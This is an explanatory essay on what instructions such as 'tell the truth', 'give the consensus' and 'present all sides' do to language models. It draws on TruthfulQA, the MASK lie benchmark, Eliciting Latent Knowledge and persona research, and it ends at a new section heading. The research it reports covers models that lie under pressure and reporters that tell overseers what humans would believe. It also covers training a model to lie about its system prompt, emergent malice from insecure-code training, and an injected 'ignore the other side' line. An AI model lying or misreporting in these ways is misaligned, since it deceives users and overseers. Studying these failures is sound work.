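# Telling language models to give the truth, the consensus or a range of opinions

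## What an instruction does, and the three things one can ask for

A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text and calculates how probable each possible continuation is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on such models, and the people who use or build them direct the output mainly by writing instructions in ordinary language. Some of these instructions concern how an answer should treat fact and opinion, such as "tell the truth", "give the consensus view" and "present all sides". These instructions have different meanings, and on some questions no answer can follow two of them at once, but it is easy to mistake them for variants of "be fair and accurate" and put two in the same request.

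### An instruction is more text

The text that a model receives before it answers is its prompt. The model reads the prompt as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. For a prompt x and an answer that consists of the tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

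P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

An instruction enters this calculation only as part of x. Training fixed the numbers that make up the model, and typing "tell the truth" doesn't change them. The model computes the probability of each answer given the instruction and the question, rather than given the question alone.

An instruction's effect is easiest to see in a base model, which has learned only to predict the next piece of text. In *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), the blogger Scott Alexander considers how models would answer the question of what happens if you break a mirror. A crude model answers that the mirror is broken, and a more advanced one answers that you get seven years of bad luck. Alexander argues that the advanced model has not made an error, because its task is to predict how texts end, and a text about breaking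 a mirror probably did end with the seven years. He supposes, without having tried it, that the same model would call the bad luck a superstition if someone asked whether it is real, because texts that raise that question tend to end that way. Instructions work the same way. "Please tell me in French" makes French likely because French usually follows such a request, and "please tell me the truth" makes likelier whatever usually follows those words. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) reported that a prompt asking for accurate answers went a significant way towards making GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, truthful, but that the model still produced popular misconceptions like the one about mirrors.

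Few people now use a base model directly. Developers first turn it into an assistant through post-training, which uses example answers and scores. This stage also teaches the model to treat some text as commands. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document on how the company's models should behave, explains that a language model can continue any text, but that OpenAI fine-tuned its own models on conversations. A conversation is a list of messages, each with a source label that the application sets and the model cannot change. OpenAI's own messages outrank those of the developer who builds an application, and the developer's outrank the user's. Quoted passages, web pages and the output of other programs have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction gives them some. Suppose a user pastes in a newspaper column that contains the sentence "ignore the other side of this argument" and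 asks for a summary. A base model treats that sentence like any other text, and the sentence may well bias what the model writes next. A model that behaves as the Model Spec describes summarises the sentence without obeying it.

The part of the prompt that a developer or operator writes, and that applies to the whole conversation, is the system prompt. Users often never see it. (OpenAI divides it in two, a "system" message from the company and a "developer" message from its customer.)

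When a user writes "tell the truth", the model has therefore already had training on truthfulness, and perhaps a system prompt about it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that only an explicit instruction can override, whereas tone and style may shift with the context. OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), users and developers can still explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one from its guess about what they would like to hear. The newsletter writer thezvi compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. If the training works as OpenAI intends, "argue for one side" should change the answer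 more visibly than "tell the truth", because it overrides a default that "tell the truth" only repeats.

### Three questions

Whether an instruction suits a question depends on what could settle the question. Three examples will do for the rest of the discussion:

- What happens if you break a mirror?
- Are the genetically modified foods now on sale safe to eat?
- Should a city expand its car-free streets?

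The question of what happens if you break a mirror has one right answer, which anyone can check. An answer may mention the superstition if it identifies it as one, but it must not present seven years of bad luck as one view among several, even if the prompt asks for a range of views.

The question of whether the foods are safe also has a true answer, but hardly anyone who asks it can check. Scientific bodies that have reviewed the evidence have found the approved crops no riskier to eat than conventional ones, but in many countries a large part of the public does not believe this. Here the experts' view stands in for the truth. Experts can be wrong, but Evans allows in *Truthful and honest AI* that a system which repeats a mistaken expert consensus might still count as truthful, since the standard is demanding and even the best human experts sometimes make false statements. For now, "tell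 the truth" and "give the view of most experts" call for the same answer about the foods. If that answer mentions the public's doubt, it should do so only as a fact about public opinion.

The street question has factual parts: what happens to shop takings, air quality and traffic on neighbouring roads. Evidence could settle all of these without settling the question, because two people who agree on every figure may still disagree about how much a quiet street matters compared with being able to drive to their door. A model told to give the truth can report the figures and say that the rest depends on priorities. If it answers only "yes", it presents an opinion as truth.

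### Truthful and honest

Even on a plainly factual question, "tell the truth" can mean two things. An answer is truthful if it matches the facts, and honest if it matches what the model itself represents as true. Evans and colleagues give the distinction a logical form, with a further term for a system whose beliefs are all correct. For every statement S:

- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
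- Honest: if the system states S, then it believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, but honesty alone is not enough. Evans gives the example of a system that believes the Earth is flat. It is honest but not truthful if it says so, and truthful but not honest if it says the Earth is round to do better on science quizzes. A system that states nothing trivially satisfies both definitions, so an evasive answer can do well on a test of truthfulness and be of no use to the person who asked.

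Honesty is hard to assess in a model because it is unclear what a model believes. Evans asks whether a model that can predict that a scientist would answer "yes" and a layperson "no" thereby knows that the answer is "yes". The food question raises the same problem, since a model that has read both the scientists and the doubters can continue a text in either voice. *Truthful AI* recommends truthfulness as the standard partly because one can check a statement against the world without settling what a machine believes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly distinguishes dishonesty, stating what the system assesses as false, from incompetence, stating a falsehood that it assesses as true. It also concedes that honesty has no operational definition where researchers cannot tell what a model assesses as true.

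One way round this is to define belief by behaviour. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, first put a model in a situation that gave it a reason to misstate a checkable fact, and recorded what it stated. They then asked it about the same fact three times in neutral terms, adding two indirect questions where the answer was yes or no, and took a consistent reply as the model's belief. They counted a statement that contradicted the belief as a lie, and a belief that contradicted the facts as an inaccuracy. By this measure Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of the examples and Grok 2 in 63%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and, if anything, less honest (−0.60). All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The method is also limited,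 even with newer models, because it only compares a model's outputs with each other and does not examine its internal workings. Still, the results show that a model that knows more is not necessarily more likely to state what it knows.

### Whose consensus

"Give the consensus view" can mean at least three things: what most experts believe, what most people believe, or a statement that a divided group would endorse. For the broken mirror, all three lead to the same answer. For the foods, they may not. Most experts believe the foods are safe, but in a country where distrust is high, most people may believe they are not. A panel drawn from both camps might sign a statement that every new crop needs testing before sale and a label on the packet. That would be a real agreement, but it would leave open whether the foods are safe.

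Each reading also needs a different method to establish the consensus. A literature review or a poll of specialists shows what experts think, and an opinion survey shows what people think. A statement that both sides would endorse may not exist until someone drafts it. For the car-free streets, it might propose a year's trial on two roads, with exemptions for deliveries and disabled residents, which perhaps no one had as their first choice. Experts could agree entirely on how the closures affect air quality and still have no special standing on whether the city should go ahead. Preference training, the form of post-training that rewards answers raters prefer, works somewhat like a vote, so it adds another majority view, that of the raters.

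### Three ways to represent disagreement

When people disagree about a question for good reasons, one may not want a single view. Pluralistic alignment is research on making models represent people's differing values and opinions instead of one averaged view. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) distinguished three forms of it in *Position*. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) applied all three to the question of car-free streets in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*.

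Overton pluralism means that one answer covers all the reasonable views. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of positions the public considers acceptable at a given time. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, the answer would set out the case for expanding the streets broadly, for expanding them with exemptions, and for keeping access as it is. A grader would check whether any supported position is missing.

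Under steerable pluralism, the model faithfully answers from a perspective or value that someone tells it to adopt. If the instruction is to put access for people with limited mobility first, the model should reason from that priority throughout. The answer is one-sided by design, so it would be a mistake to mark it down for lack of balance.

A model has distributional pluralism if, over repeated samples, it gives each answer as often as a stated population does. In Wu and Bodhwani's hypothetical example, 50% of residents want broad expansion, 30% want expansion with exemptions and 20% want no change. About half of a large batch of answers should therefore favour broad expansion, and an evaluator would compare the model's shares with the residents'. A user who asks once sees one opinion and cannot tell whether the model has this property. Wu and Bodhwani insist that any claim of pluralism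 must name the reference population, the people whose opinions count as the standard. The shares may well differ between everyone in the city, the people who live on the affected streets and the shopkeepers who trade there.

Training does not favour the three forms equally. In *Pluralistic Alignment*, a lecture at Stanford, Sorensen (2025) pointed out that learning to predict text means learning a distribution, which suits base models to distributional pluralism. Rewarding the best-rated answer, by contrast, pushes a model to give that answer every time. But people seldom write out every side of a question on the internet, so post-training can help with Overton pluralism to the extent that raters like answers that do.

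The scheme leaves it unclear which questions deserve several answers. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree with it. They call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant swaths of the population would agree. An answer can therefore meet either definition through evidence or through popularity, and on the food question the two conflict. The evidence doesn't support "These foods are dangerous", but enough people believe it for it to count as reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly defined window leads to false balance, and they propose, among other remedies, stating the support or certainty behind each view. That helps only if the answer distinguishes support from certainty, since a view can have a lot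 of one and very little of the other.

### What it means for an instruction to fail

People who complain that a model ignored an instruction may mean either of two things. Sometimes the model did not do what the user asked. The user asked for the view of most experts on modified foods and got the public's worries, or asked for the case against car-free streets and got a survey of both sides. OpenAI lists several reasons why its models still depart from the Model Spec: training lags behind the document, no training covers every situation, and a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation. One can measure such failures because there is a definite request to compare the answer with.

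In other cases the request was not definite. "Give the consensus on modified foods" fits three different answers, and a model that picks one of them has not disobeyed, even if the user wanted another. A user who tells a model to "present all sides" of the broken mirror is asking for sides that do not exist. OpenAI says of its own drafting that "be honest" is a good value but "not a complete decision procedure". CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that, under the October 2026 revision, models are to understand what people intend and value instead of simply following instructions literally. thezvi notes that when a question is ambiguous, the model should cover the possible meanings if it can and seek clarification as needed. That is sensible when the user has a meaning in mind. But a user who has never thought about whose consensus to ask for has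 no intention on that point for the model to recover, and a researcher who scores the answer will have to choose a reading on the user's behalf.

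## The argument that no wording can guarantee the truth

Scott Alexander argued on Astral Codex Ten in July 2022 that no wording of a prompt can guarantee a true answer, even when the question has one true answer, the user wants it, and the prompt says "tell the truth". He gave two reasons. First, a base model predicts text, so "tell me the truth" leads it to produce the kind of text in which that phrase occurs, which may not be true. Second, training the model on answers marked right or wrong does not solve this problem, because people mark answers according to what they believe.

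### The phrase selects texts

Alexander thought that adding "please tell me the truth" to the question about the broken mirror might produce a better answer, but he worried about the situations in which people use the phrase. They seldom say "tell me the truth" to someone they trust. Courts make witnesses swear to tell nothing but the truth because a trial gives people strong reasons to lie. If lies follow the phrase more often than they follow questions in general, adding it makes a base model more likely to state a falsehood.

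Some invented figures show how this would work. Take 10,000 answers in a model's training text, of which 8,000 (80%) are true. Suppose that "tell me the truth" comes before 1% of the true answers and 3% of the false ones. That makes 80 true answers and 60 false ones, so only 57% of the answers that follow the phrase are true. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new information, gives the same result:

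P(true | phrase) = (0.80 × 0.01) / (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.20 × 0.03) ≈ 0.57

A model that reproduced these frequencies exactly would be right less often with the instruction than without it. If the two rates were swapped, so that the phrase came before 3% of the true answers and 1% of the false ones, it would precede 240 true answers and 20 false ones, and 92% would be true. Whether the same wording helps therefore depends on these rates in the training text, which the user cannot see. To bring the share of true answers to 99%, the phrase would have to be about 25 times as common before true answers as before false ones. To reach 100%, it could never come before a false answer.

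Alexander did not claim to know the real rates, and his courtroom example doesn't establish them. Witnesses may lie more than people chatting with friends and still lie less than they would without the oath. Whether the oath reduces lying makes no difference to a predictor, which learns only which texts follow which. But a prompt contains more than the one phrase. "Please tell me the truth: what happens when you break a mirror?" reads more like the opening of an article about superstitions than like a trial transcript. The rates that matter are those for the whole prompt, and they could be far more favourable than those for the phrase alone.

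*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a predictor of what a "camera" will show. The camera is the whole process by which events in the world become text on the internet and then training data. A prompt specifies text that the camera has already shown, and the model predicts what it will show next. A user can therefore condition the model on an observation, such as a document that calls itself accurate, but not on the fact that the document is accurate.

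Hubinger and colleagues tried this on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, using the alignment problem, which is the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that no single solution exists. When they presented the same title as a technical report from the Alignment Research Center, the model wrote an introduction that claimed to present a full solution. They pointed out that they could not tell whether this was the model's best attempt at a solution, and that the model's post-training made the result harder to interpret.

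Adding detail to the prompt helps, such as describing a document that several reliable sources have reviewed and that was not published on April Fools' Day. Developers could also train a model on text that includes its date and web address, so that a prompt can specify an article from a newspaper's own site instead of just mentioning the newspaper. But the address is only one more piece of evidence, and someone may have faked it. In the calculation above, every detail that is more common around true answers than around false ones improves the odds, and a prompt can contain many such details. None of them helps when a falsehood appears in the same contexts as the truth, such as a mistake that every textbook of a period repeats.

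Hubinger and colleagues also thought there was a limit to what one should ask a model for. In 1990 an exceptionally strong game of chess was almost certainly played by humans, but by 2022 it was almost certainly played by a program. Similarly, if a prompt calls for something better than any person could write, the most likely author is an AI, possibly a hostile or deceptive one, and the model will predict what that AI would write. They hoped that careful conditioning could safely elicit anything a conceivable person or group could have produced, and thought it unsafe to go beyond that. The questions about the mirror and the modified foods fall well within this limit, because people have already written good answers to both.

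### Labelled answers leave the rule open

Alexander argued that training a model on answers marked right and wrong would not guarantee the truth either. Suppose the examples say that nothing happens when you break a mirror or step on a crack, and that anyone who says otherwise is superstitious. A model could fit them by giving that reply to every question, including what happens if you stick a fork in an electrical socket. Adding an example about electric shocks rules this out, but other rules still fit, such as "say what the top-voted answer on Quora would say". Each further example excludes some rules, but one can never be sure that "tell the truth" is the only one left.

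One of the remaining rules is to say what the person who marks the answers believes. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, built a research programme at the Alignment Research Center around it. They imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show after a given sequence of actions. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that it still shows a diamond. To forecast the picture correctly, the predictor must somewhere represent the tampering, although nobody watching the screen could notice it. Christiano and colleagues wanted to add a second part, the reporter, that would use the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

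People would train the reporter on simple scenes, where they are sure of the right answers. This training could produce either of two reporters, which give the same answers in those scenes. The direct translator puts what the predictor has inferred into terms that people use, so when a thief has tampered with the camera, it answers that the diamond is gone. The human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the video, so in the same case it answers that the diamond is safe.

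Suppose that people label 1,000 answers and get 10 wrong because they share a misconception. The direct translator agrees with 990 of the labels, while the human simulator agrees with all 1,000 because it reproduces the misconception. Training reduces a model's disagreement with the labels, so it favours the simulator. If the labellers make no mistakes, both reporters match all 1,000 labels and the data favours neither. Which one develops then depends on the training method's inductive bias, its tendency to arrive at some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Perfect labels therefore remove the penalty for telling the truth but do not ensure that the model learns to tell it.

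The problem arises only when labellers make mistakes that the simulator can copy. If a labeller presses the wrong key at random, a model of human belief predicts the error no better than a model of the facts does. The simulator can copy shared misconceptions, which are more common on some subjects than others. Labellers will hardly ever mark as fact the claim that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. But labellers drawn from a public that distrusts genetically modified foods might consistently mark "they are safe to eat" as wrong, and a model trained on those labels could then say the foods are unsafe when asked for the truth.

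Alexander wrote as if one wrong label out of thousands were enough to keep training from finding the honest reporter. Christiano and colleagues did the same in the main part of their report, but their appendix allows for some errors. If the training method already favours the honest reporter, a few errors will not change that, and a method that needs only 10,000 examples to find the honest reporter can tolerate any error rate well below 1 in 10,000. They also suggested that developers could get better labels by penalising an answer only when a labeller is confident that another is clearly better, training a second AI to point out how a labeller might be mistaken, and rechecking the few labels that have an unusually large influence on the result.

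Christiano and colleagues were more worried that, even with perfect labels, a reporter that translates what the predictor knows and one that simulates a human would score equally well. Rewarding simplicity might favor the translator, since the predictor has already located the diamond and reading off its position seems easier than imitating a human mind. But a predictor could represent the world atom by atom, and translating that into human terms might be more complicated than imitating a human. The Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better ideas, and according to Alexander it received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more. The center's *ELK prize results* describe how a human simulator could pass that test too, by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among the situations a human would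 consider possible.

These counterexamples are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works in the worst case, so they counted a method as a failure if they could imagine one plausible predictor, however unlikely, for which it would fail. Their work therefore does not show that training usually yields a human simulator. They thought existing techniques might work in practice on cases like the vault, for instance by training many different reporters and treating an action as suspect if any of them reports tampering. But they expected these techniques to break down for very capable systems that do their own planning.

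### Why French is easier

Alexander himself objected that a request for an answer in French works by the same mechanism, and that language models follow such requests easily. So the fact that a model predicts text is no reason to think it will ignore an instruction.

That is right, and it refutes the claim that a truth instruction cannot work because the model is only completing text. But French is unusually easy to ask for. Anyone who knows the language can tell whether an answer is in French by reading it, whereas checking whether an answer is true requires looking at something besides the answer. Few texts promise French and continue in English, so the ratio between the two rates in the calculation above would be enormous. Labels are nearly perfect too, because French speakers are almost never wrong about whether a sentence is in French. A model that learned to write what labellers take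 for French would therefore write French, even on subjects the training examples never covered.

How much truth is like French in this respect depends on the question. The mirror superstition is so well known that nearly every labeller will mark it correctly. For modified foods, both the text and the labels depend on whom the writers and labellers trust. For a question that no one can yet answer, neither the text nor the labels give the model anything reliable to learn from.

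### Models after post-training

A different objection is that, after post-training, it may make no sense to describe ChatGPT and its rivals as predicting which texts contain "tell me the truth".

Alexander discussed this in a later post on Astral Codex Ten, drawing on an essay by Janus, which presents language models as simulators that can play any character. Janus described a user who got a poor answer from a GPT model, then got a good one by asking how a super-smart AI would answer the question. The model had first continued a text about the question and then a text about a clever AI. Alexander had thought that post-training stopped models from simulating. He came to believe that a model trained on human ratings still only simulates, but always the same character, a helpful, harmless and honest assistant.

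Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop this idea more fully in *The Persona Selection Model*, published on the research blog of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They say a model learns during its first training to simulate people, fictional characters and AI systems, and post-training then refines one of these characters, which they call the Assistant. Part of their evidence comes from odd side effects of training. A model trained to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests also began to express a wish to harm people. Training on the same code had no such broad effect when the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what sort of character would respond to each request in that way. Someone who adds security holes to code unasked is probably malicious, while someone who writes them on request is just following instructions.

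A developer who wants a model to keep its system prompt secret could train it to say falsely that it doesn't know the contents, or to say that it can't disclose them. Both replies keep the secret, but Marks and colleagues predict that training it to give the false one would make the Assistant character more willing to lie in general. If so, a model's response to "tell the truth" depends partly on training examples unrelated to that instruction.

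Other findings suggest that an assistant is more than one character among many. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which some post-trained models could identify text they had written themselves, while base models could not, and interprets this as recognition of the Assistant's writing. Hubinger and colleagues considered it plausible but uncertain that training on human ratings merely makes a predictor behave as if it had received a certain prompt. They worried that it might instead produce an agent that pursues high ratings and deceives people if that helps. Marks and colleagues are also unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account explains.

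The argument about truth does not depend much on whether an assistant is still a predictor. If it is, it now mostly predicts one character, whom developers have trained to be honest, and what witnesses say in court no longer matters much. If it is not, its behaviour comes from the examples and ratings used in post-training. In both cases, Alexander's point about prediction loses most of its force, his point about labels matters more, and any guarantee of truth would have to come from the training.

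Some evidence suggests that training also shapes the character more effectively than prompting does. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three open models further on specialised examples to give them 11 characters, including humorous, caring and malevolent ones. They report that this shaped the models more effectively than system prompts did. A trained character can still slip. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identified a direction in models' internal activity that tracks how strongly they are playing the Assistant. In a conversation with a simulated user in emotional distress, Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from the Assistant as the exchange went on. An instruction at the start of such a conversation might therefore have less effect on later answers than on the first.

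### Can a model learn a truthful character from text?

The training text comes from both careful and careless writers, and a model might learn to tell them apart. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that this is how models come to separate truth from falsehood although nobody has labelled the text. Sources that tend to be right, such as public health agencies and good newspapers, resemble each other in style and in the facts they accept, so a model can learn to represent them as a group. The paper calls what such a group has in common a persona. A model that has learned a truthful persona could apply it to subjects on which it has seen no correct answers from a particular writer.

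The researchers tested the idea with invented arithmetic, in which each symbol had a correct meaning and an incorrect one. For example, combining 3 and 2 might correctly give 5 (addition) and incorrectly give 1 (subtraction). They trained a small language model from scratch on equations by imaginary writers. In one version, some writers were reliable on all four symbols and another was unreliable on all of them. The model then saw new writers use only three of the symbols and had to predict how they would use the fourth. It predicted correct results for writers who had been reliable on the first three and incorrect results for those who had not. In a second version, each of the original writers was reliable on only two symbols, with little overlap between them. The model then predicted false results on the fourth symbol even for the most reliable new writer, because the original writer whom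 this one most resembled got that symbol wrong. Both versions included correct equations for every symbol, but the model could make use of them only when the same writers tended to be right on all the symbols.

Joshi and colleagues also looked inside the small model just before it produced a result. They could read off both the correct and the incorrect result, whichever kind of writer the model was imitating. It seemed to compute both and then output the one that matched the writer. The experiment cannot show whether large models do the same. If they do, training for truthfulness only has to teach the model which of two available answers to give, and does not have to teach it the facts.

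Their experiments with a real language model, an early open assistant called Alpaca, support the same conclusion. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Fine-tuning Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions raised the share of truthful answers to the others from 39% to 74%, as scored by an automated judge. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 10%. The questions were factually unrelated, so knowing that blood type has no influence on personality should not help with a question about the climate. Fine-tuning on ordinary quiz questions and search queries did not help, so it is unlikely that the model had just become better at answering questions.

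The results are weaker on a second set of questions about misconceptions, from another source. Fine-tuning on truthful answers raised the score from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, though fine-tuning on false answers still lowered it to 31%. The paper also notes that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, so a model can learn to say "no" without becoming more truthful. It acknowledges showing only that some shared feature exists, without identifying it. If that feature is a formal style, the model will treat false statements written in that style as true.

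More recent work has strengthened the claim that assistants take their character from text. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned models on third-person stories about human characters and found that the characters' traits and behaviour could carry over to the Assistant, although the stories gave no direct evidence of what the Assistant is like. Honest characters might pass on their honesty in this way, but bad traits can carry over too, and developers do not control most of the text a model is trained on. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the assistant as a patchwork of fragments from many speakers, which may bring values that nobody intended.

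Even a wholly honest character would not guarantee true answers. Marks and colleagues imagine a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The story's author may have wanted the character to make a mistake, or may not have known the right temperature. An assistant can be wrong for the second reason, when its character is honest but the model behind it lacks the fact. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its reasoning but began its answer by calling it incorrect, then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues attribute this to a strong bias towards answering "no" to simple arithmetic questions, and think the model was trying and failing to play a consistent character.

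The problem with labels also affects the idea of a truthful character. In the earlier example, 10 of the 1,000 labelled answers are wrong because the labellers share a misconception. The obvious character to have given exactly those answers is a well-informed, sincere person who shares that misconception, and this person's answers are the same as the human simulator's. Learning the truthful persona from ordinary text instead of labels does not avoid the problem. Joshi and colleagues define truthful text as text that agrees with what most experts in a field accept, and they expect no truthful behaviour on matters where the training text contains no true statements. A model that has learned such a character may be as reliable as the best human writers, but the hypothesis gives no reason to think it would correct a mistake they all make.

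### No guarantee is not no effect

Alexander's exact claim, that no wording ensures a true answer, therefore holds, but wording can still affect how often answers are true. In the invented example, the same phrase moved the share of true answers from 80% to either 57% or 92%, depending on the text the model had learned from. With a trained assistant, there is good reason to expect the instruction to improve the answers or leave them unchanged, because post-training has already encouraged what the instruction asks for. This kind of argument cannot establish how large the change is.

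A guarantee is also a lot to ask. Asking a doctor to be truthful does not guarantee the truth either, since the doctor may be mistaken or may lie. *Eliciting latent knowledge* adds a third possibility: a model may represent the right answer internally and still state the wrong one, because training has taught it to report what its judges would believe. Instructing the model to tell the truth does not fix this if it learned what "the truth" means from those same judges.

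Where a guarantee is available, it comes from checking the answer. Hubinger and colleagues considered accepting a model's output only if it was a proof that a computer could verify. The verifier would reject an invalid proof regardless of the prompt or the character the model was playing. They doubted that this would be widely useful, because people can state very few of the things they want from an AI in a form that a machine can verify. Claims about the safety of modified foods or the effect of car-free streets on shop takings can't be proved like theorems, so someone has to examine the evidence to check them.

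## What instructions to be truthful achieve when measured

How much a request for the truth helps depends on why the model would otherwise have answered falsely. It may repeat a popular misconception, lack the fact, overstate what a source found, or state something it represents as false because the prompt gives it a reason to. An instruction supplies no facts, so it can prevent only falsehoods that the model can recognise. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, apply this limit when they define a lie, counting only statements that the model believes to be false, because someone with access only to the model could, in principle, detect them.

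### Copied misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced the 817 questions about popular misconceptions that Joshi and colleagues later used to test Alpaca. One is the question about the broken mirror, and others concern health, law and conspiracy theories. Lin and colleagues call the false answers that a model copies from its training text "imitative falsehoods". They tested several models, including GPT-3, and the best gave true answers to 58% of the questions. A human participant gave true answers to 94%, but had the advantage of internet access.

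The 58% came from the largest version of GPT-3 with a "helpful" prompt, which encouraged it to be truthful. With the default prompt, a series of ordinary trivia questions, the same model scored 20%. The instruction seems to have nearly tripled the share of answers counted as true. Lin and colleagues counted an answer as true if it asserted nothing false, so "I have no comment" was a true answer to every question. They therefore also scored whether each answer was informative, meaning that it reduced the uncertainty the question raised.

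| Prompt given to GPT-3 | True | Informative | Both true and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default (trivia questions) | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| No prompt | 28.9% | 94.0% | 23.4% |
| Helpful | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
| Harmful (encourages falsehood) | 12.5% | 97.7% | 10.9% |

Subtracting the last column from the first gives the share of answers that were true but uninformative. That share rose from 2.2% with the default prompt to 36.7% with the helpful one, which accounts for more than nine-tenths of the increase in true answers. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose by 3.2 percentage points, or about 26 questions, and the model did slightly better on that measure with no prompt.

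A likely reason is that a prompt can easily get a model to decline, just as it can get it to answer in French. "I have no comment" can follow any question and requires no knowledge. To correct a misconception, the model must make a particular true answer more probable than the popular false one, and the instruction doesn't identify the true answer. The prompt still helped, since false answers fell from about 80% to 42%, and on a medical question no answer is usually better than a wrong one.

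The way Lin and colleagues chose the questions exaggerates the effect a little. They tested 437 of them on GPT-3 with the default prompt and dropped any that it consistently got right, so its score with that prompt was bound to be low. On the other 380, which they wrote without testing them on the model, the average truth score still rose from 0.28 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1.

TruthfulQA became known for a different result, that larger models were less truthful. The smallest GPT-3 gave true answers to 37% of the questions and the largest to 20%. Part of this gap again comes from answers that were true but uninformative. Asked about breaking a mirror, the smallest model answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. The largest model gave answers that were both true and informative to 18% of the questions,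 and the smallest to 14%. Misconceptions also mattered, because larger models did better than smaller ones when Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into plain trivia.

The benchmark is now mostly of historical interest. Lin and colleagues later added results for newer models, and the best, a version of GPT-3 with a web browser, still scored well below the human participant. Ren and colleagues reported that by early 2025 still larger models had reversed the trend with size, and most leading models scored high on tests of truthfulness. The questions have been public since 2021, so newer models may have been trained on the answers. Lin and colleagues also warned that a high score would not show that a model is truthful in a specialised field. For a superstition as famous as the one about mirrors, an instruction to tell the truth would probably now change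 few answers.

### Missing knowledge

When Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3 to multiply 1241 by 123, it answered 14812 instead of 152,643. The model had not learned to multiply large numbers, so this error did not come from a popular misconception, and asking for accuracy would not have taught it to multiply. An instruction to write out the working may help with a calculation, because the intermediate steps become part of the text that the model continues, but it cannot supply a date of birth that the model never learned.

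An instruction can change whether a model guesses. "Do not make anything up" and "say so if you don't know" both tell it to decline when it lacks the answer. To follow them, it has to distinguish answers it has learned from guesses. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model has learned the answers to 60 out of 100 questions, guesses the other 40 and gets 10 of those right. It gives 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones. If it could identify every guess and decline instead, it would give 60 right answers and no wrong ones, and leave 40 questions unanswered. The instruction would remove all 30 errors but also lose the 10 correct guesses.

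A real model will be worse at this. Suppose it recognises only half of its guesses, and also declines 10 questions that it could have answered. It then gets 55 right and 15 wrong, and leaves 30 unanswered. This is better than 70 right and 30 wrong only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. If the harm and the good are equal, the two results are equally valuable (70 − 30 = 55 − 15).

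The same reasoning gives a rule for a single question. If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a right one does good, and the model has a probability p of being right, then answering is worthwhile when

p > c / (1 + c)

If a right answer gains one point, a wrong answer loses c points and declining to answer scores zero, then for c = 1 the model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. For c = 9 it should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. The instruction "Do not make anything up" doesn't specify c, so the model's threshold comes from its training. A user who finds that the model declines or guesses too often may do better to explain how serious an error would be.

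In TruthfulQA, the helpful prompt nearly halved GPT-3's false answers, but the share of informative answers fell from 98% to 63%. This trade-off looks good partly because the questions were chosen to trip the model up, so most of the answers it withheld would have been wrong. On ordinary questions, which GPT-3 more often got right, the same caution would have meant losing more correct answers.

The user can also check for signs of guessing without relying on the instruction. In MASK, Ren and colleagues recorded that a model had no belief if its answers to the repeated neutral question disagreed. Anyone can do the same check by asking again in a new conversation. If the answers vary, they are probably guesses, but consistent answers may still be wrong because a model can repeat the same misconception each time.

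Another remedy is to put the facts into the prompt, for example by pasting in an article and asking for a summary. The model then doesn't have to supply the facts from its training, but its summary has to keep to the article.

### When asking for accuracy backfires

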